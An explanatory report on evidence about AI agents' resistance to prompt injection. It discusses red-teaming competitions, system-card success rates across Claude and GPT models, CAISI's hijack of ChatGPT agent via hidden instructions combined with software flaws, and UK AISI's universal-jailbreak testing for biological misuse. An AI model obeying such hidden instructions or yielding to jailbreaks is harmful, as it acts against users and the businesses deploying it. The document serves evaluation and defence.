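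The lower rates don't show that models improved between the two competitions, because the organisers changed the scenarios and the definition of success, and the researchers calculated the rates differently. Keeping one old model in every competition would be a better way to measure progress. If attacks succeeded as often as before against the old model but less often against the new ones, the new models would probably be safer.

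Attackers would keep trying even at 0.5%. For every model in the second competition, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked. But participants could read the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which a thief usually couldn't. On the other hand, each attack had only one turn to work, so the competition didn't measure attacks that build up over several emails.

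CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A tester with a limited budget could therefore start with attacks that have beaten a robust model.

Gray Swan, the security company that hosts the competitions, now runs them regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the second competition between late 2025 and August 2026. It also describes a new three-week bug bounty in which outsiders attack agents together with the software around them in real products. Buyers should learn more from this bounty than from an attack on a model in a simulated workplace, provided the organisers publish how many people attacked each product and for how long.

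### Does the next model do better?

The clearest published comparison is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. The card, which describes how Anthropic tested the model, compares Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on four kinds of prompt injection test. The figures below are for both models with extended thinking turned on, which lets them reason before answering.

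| Test | Tries per scenario | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, chance of at least one success | 15 | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Coding, scenarios broken | 200 | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Coding with a filter | 200 | 15 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer screen | 200 | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Controlling a screen with a filter | 200 | 8 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 |
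| Web browsing with two safeguards | 10 | 1 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Opus 5 did better on every test, so a lucky result on one of them is unlikely to explain the difference, but some of the comparisons are stronger than others. The Gray Swan benchmark uses 1,130 attacks that competition participants had already written, so none were tailored to Opus 5. In the coding test, the automated attacker had practised on earlier models, which may have left it better prepared for Opus 4.8. In the screen-control test, the attacker practised directly on the test scenarios, which makes the result stronger evidence, although there were only 14 scenarios.

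An average can also hide a serious weakness. Without a filter, 0.54% of the screen-control attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, or about 15 of 2,800. All the successful attacks were in one scenario, so the success rate there was about 7.5%. If that scenario resembled the refund assistant, the 7.5% would matter much more to the shop than the average.

New releases don't always resist attacks better. On the same Gray Swan benchmark, attackers had a 20.8% chance of beating OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within 15 tries and a 20.0% chance of beating GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of its successor. The other two versions of GPT-5.6 were easier to beat, at 30.4% and 43.9%. Anthropic ran these tests on its competitor's publicly available models and has an interest in the ranking. But it would gain little by making two OpenAI models look equally good, so the lack of progress between them is more believable than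 the exact size of their gap with Claude.

Models from the same developer can also differ widely in how vulnerable they are to attack. In the browsing test without safeguards, 29.7% of attacks succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5. This is another reason to retest the assistant before switching models, even if both come from the same developer.

Benchmarks become less informative as models improve. On an older Gray Swan benchmark, an attacker had a 4.7% chance of beating Claude Opus 4.5 with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped using the benchmark built from the spring 2025 competition because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. The newer benchmark, which uses different attacks, again showed differences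 between the models.

### What caused the improvement?

Outside testing probably helped, since Gray Swan gives developers the attacks that worked on their own models and the developers can train on them. But the system card can't show how much of the improvement came from those attacks, because the models it compares differ in much more than their training against prompt injection. The sharing also makes the benchmark results harder to interpret, since a new model may have trained on attacks similar to the ones in the test.

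A developer could answer the question by training two copies of the same model, one with the attacks from the latest competition and one without. New attackers would try to manipulate both copies without knowing which was which. If the copy trained on the attacks resisted only those attacks, that would show it had memorised examples.

Something close to this experiment already exists for filters, because a developer can turn a filter on and off without changing the model. Anthropic let an automated attacker make 100 attempts in each of a set of browsing environments. Without safeguards, 8.0% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded. The company's old safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, while its improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%. Evidently, knowing that a product has a filter isn't enough to judge how safe it is. These results come from Anthropic's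 own attacker, and a determined outsider might find weaknesses that it missed.

The shop should also check which safeguards it would get. Anthropic runs its filters in many of its own products, but a company that rents the model and writes its own software around it may not have the same protection. The results without safeguards are the more cautious guide for that company.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* draws a hopeful conclusion from the browsing test, in which no attack beat the two safeguards. But even with no successes in 129 scenarios, an attacker given ten tries at each might still be able to break as many as 2.3% of similar scenarios. OpenAI has said that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Outlook on AI Browser Security Is Bleak*.

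Willison (2026) takes a position between the two. He describes some 6,000 failed attempts to manipulate an assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6, whose prompt told it never to reveal secrets or run commands in response to an email. He thinks developers' training has made such attacks much harder, but he would still not deploy a system in which a successful attack could do irreversible damage. His caution seems right for the refund assistant, since the shop can bear one undeserved kettle refund more easily than the loss of everything in the account.

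### The test of ChatGPT agent

The best case for outside testing comes from ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that can operate websites and a computer for a user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI's specialists studied the product before its release in July 2025 and attacked it afterwards. They found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain conditions, these would have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites where they were logged in.

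CAISI at first thought that other protections in the product made the flaws impossible to exploit. It then found that an attacker could get past those protections by hijacking the agent with hidden instructions, and the complete attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

In this attack, minor weaknesses became serious in combination. CAISI had experts in both the model and the software, and it used ChatGPT agent to help look for the flaws. A team that tested only one of the two might have recorded either another successful prompt injection or two software flaws of no practical importance.

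It also shows why a company may be able to stop an attack quickly without making the model resistant. Suppose attackers can exploit the two software flaws every time and the hijacking works half the time. Retraining that cuts the hijacking rate from 50% to 5% would leave the complete attack working once in 20 tries. Repairing a software flaw the attack depends on would stop it completely, even if the model still obeyed the hidden instructions half the time. OpenAI doesn't say which part it repaired. One business day is very little time to retrain and check a large model, so OpenAI probably changed the software around the model.

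UK AISI's work with OpenAI was longer and had a different goal. From May to August 2025, its testers looked for jailbreaks that would get ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 to help with biological misuse, including weapons. They attacked a version of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked again. Unlike the fixed tests, this process repeatedly tested the safeguards against people who adapt. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes, internal policies and the reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

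UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product or how it enforced its rules, and others led it to retrain its filters. Some of the flaws were ordinary configuration mistakes that let harmful material in or out unchecked. By the end, the testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but they needed sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while developing them. A real attacker would probably have been banned before finding one. The repairs made attacks slower and easier to notice, which a success rate measured with bans switched off would not show.

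### What outsiders confirmed

Nearly all of these details come from OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI identified security issues and that the companies made concrete improvements in response. It does not mention the 50% success rate or the one-day repair, and refers readers to the companies' own posts. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave its testers deep access, including details of their safeguards, but it gives no findings. OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end, but UK AISI's own statement does not include that judgement.

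Neither government body disputes the companies' accounts, and both direct readers to those accounts, which is some reason to trust them. News coverage adds little independent evidence. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* says that OpenAI's engineers initially thought the two flaws were harmless, whereas OpenAI's post says that CAISI did. This matters because an outside test is more useful if it finds a danger that the owner has dismissed. CyberScoop bases its account on the post, so the post is the better source.

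OpenAI says it fixed the attack on ChatGPT agent, but neither OpenAI nor CAISI says whether the testers then tried a modified version of the attack, which is the most important omission in these accounts. The accounts also leave out the full scope of the testing, the number of attacks that failed and a list of findings that remain open. OpenAI writes that "some" of UK AISI's reports led to each kind of repair, but doesn't say whether every report led to one. Anthropic says it patched the flaw involving false claims of human review, but says only that it is using a newer jailbreak, which the testers produced with an automated system, to improve its safeguards.

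A developer can publish the number of open findings, their severity and the date of the last retest without explaining how any attack works. Developers can have good reasons to withhold the details, because a detailed list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers, and a company that had to publish every finding might invite fewer testers.

System cards differ just as much in what they disclose. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared four developers' documents in 2026. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 covered four kinds of agent and showed how the attack success rate rose with more attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, which covered only known attacks on the product's connections to other services. Meta published results on 97 tasks from a public benchmark, and Google's documents for its Gemini 3 models contained no prompt injection results. VentureBeat also reported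 that an earlier OpenAI card, for the original GPT-5, described more than 5,000 hours of testing by over 400 outsiders, figures that measure effort rather than how often attacks succeeded.

A buyer can't tell whether the missing results are worse than the published ones or the developers measured something else. Even the fullest card has gaps, because Anthropic released Opus 5 before it could report on the bug bounty in which outsiders attack the latest model directly. It promised to add those results later.

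The shop can ask its supplier for the figures missing from the card, starting with the success rate after as many attempts as an attacker could make by email. It can also have the outside testers write fresh attacks against the new model. If an attack works on the model but the refund function blocks the payment, the shop can report the attack to the supplier and keep the assistant running while waiting for a better model.
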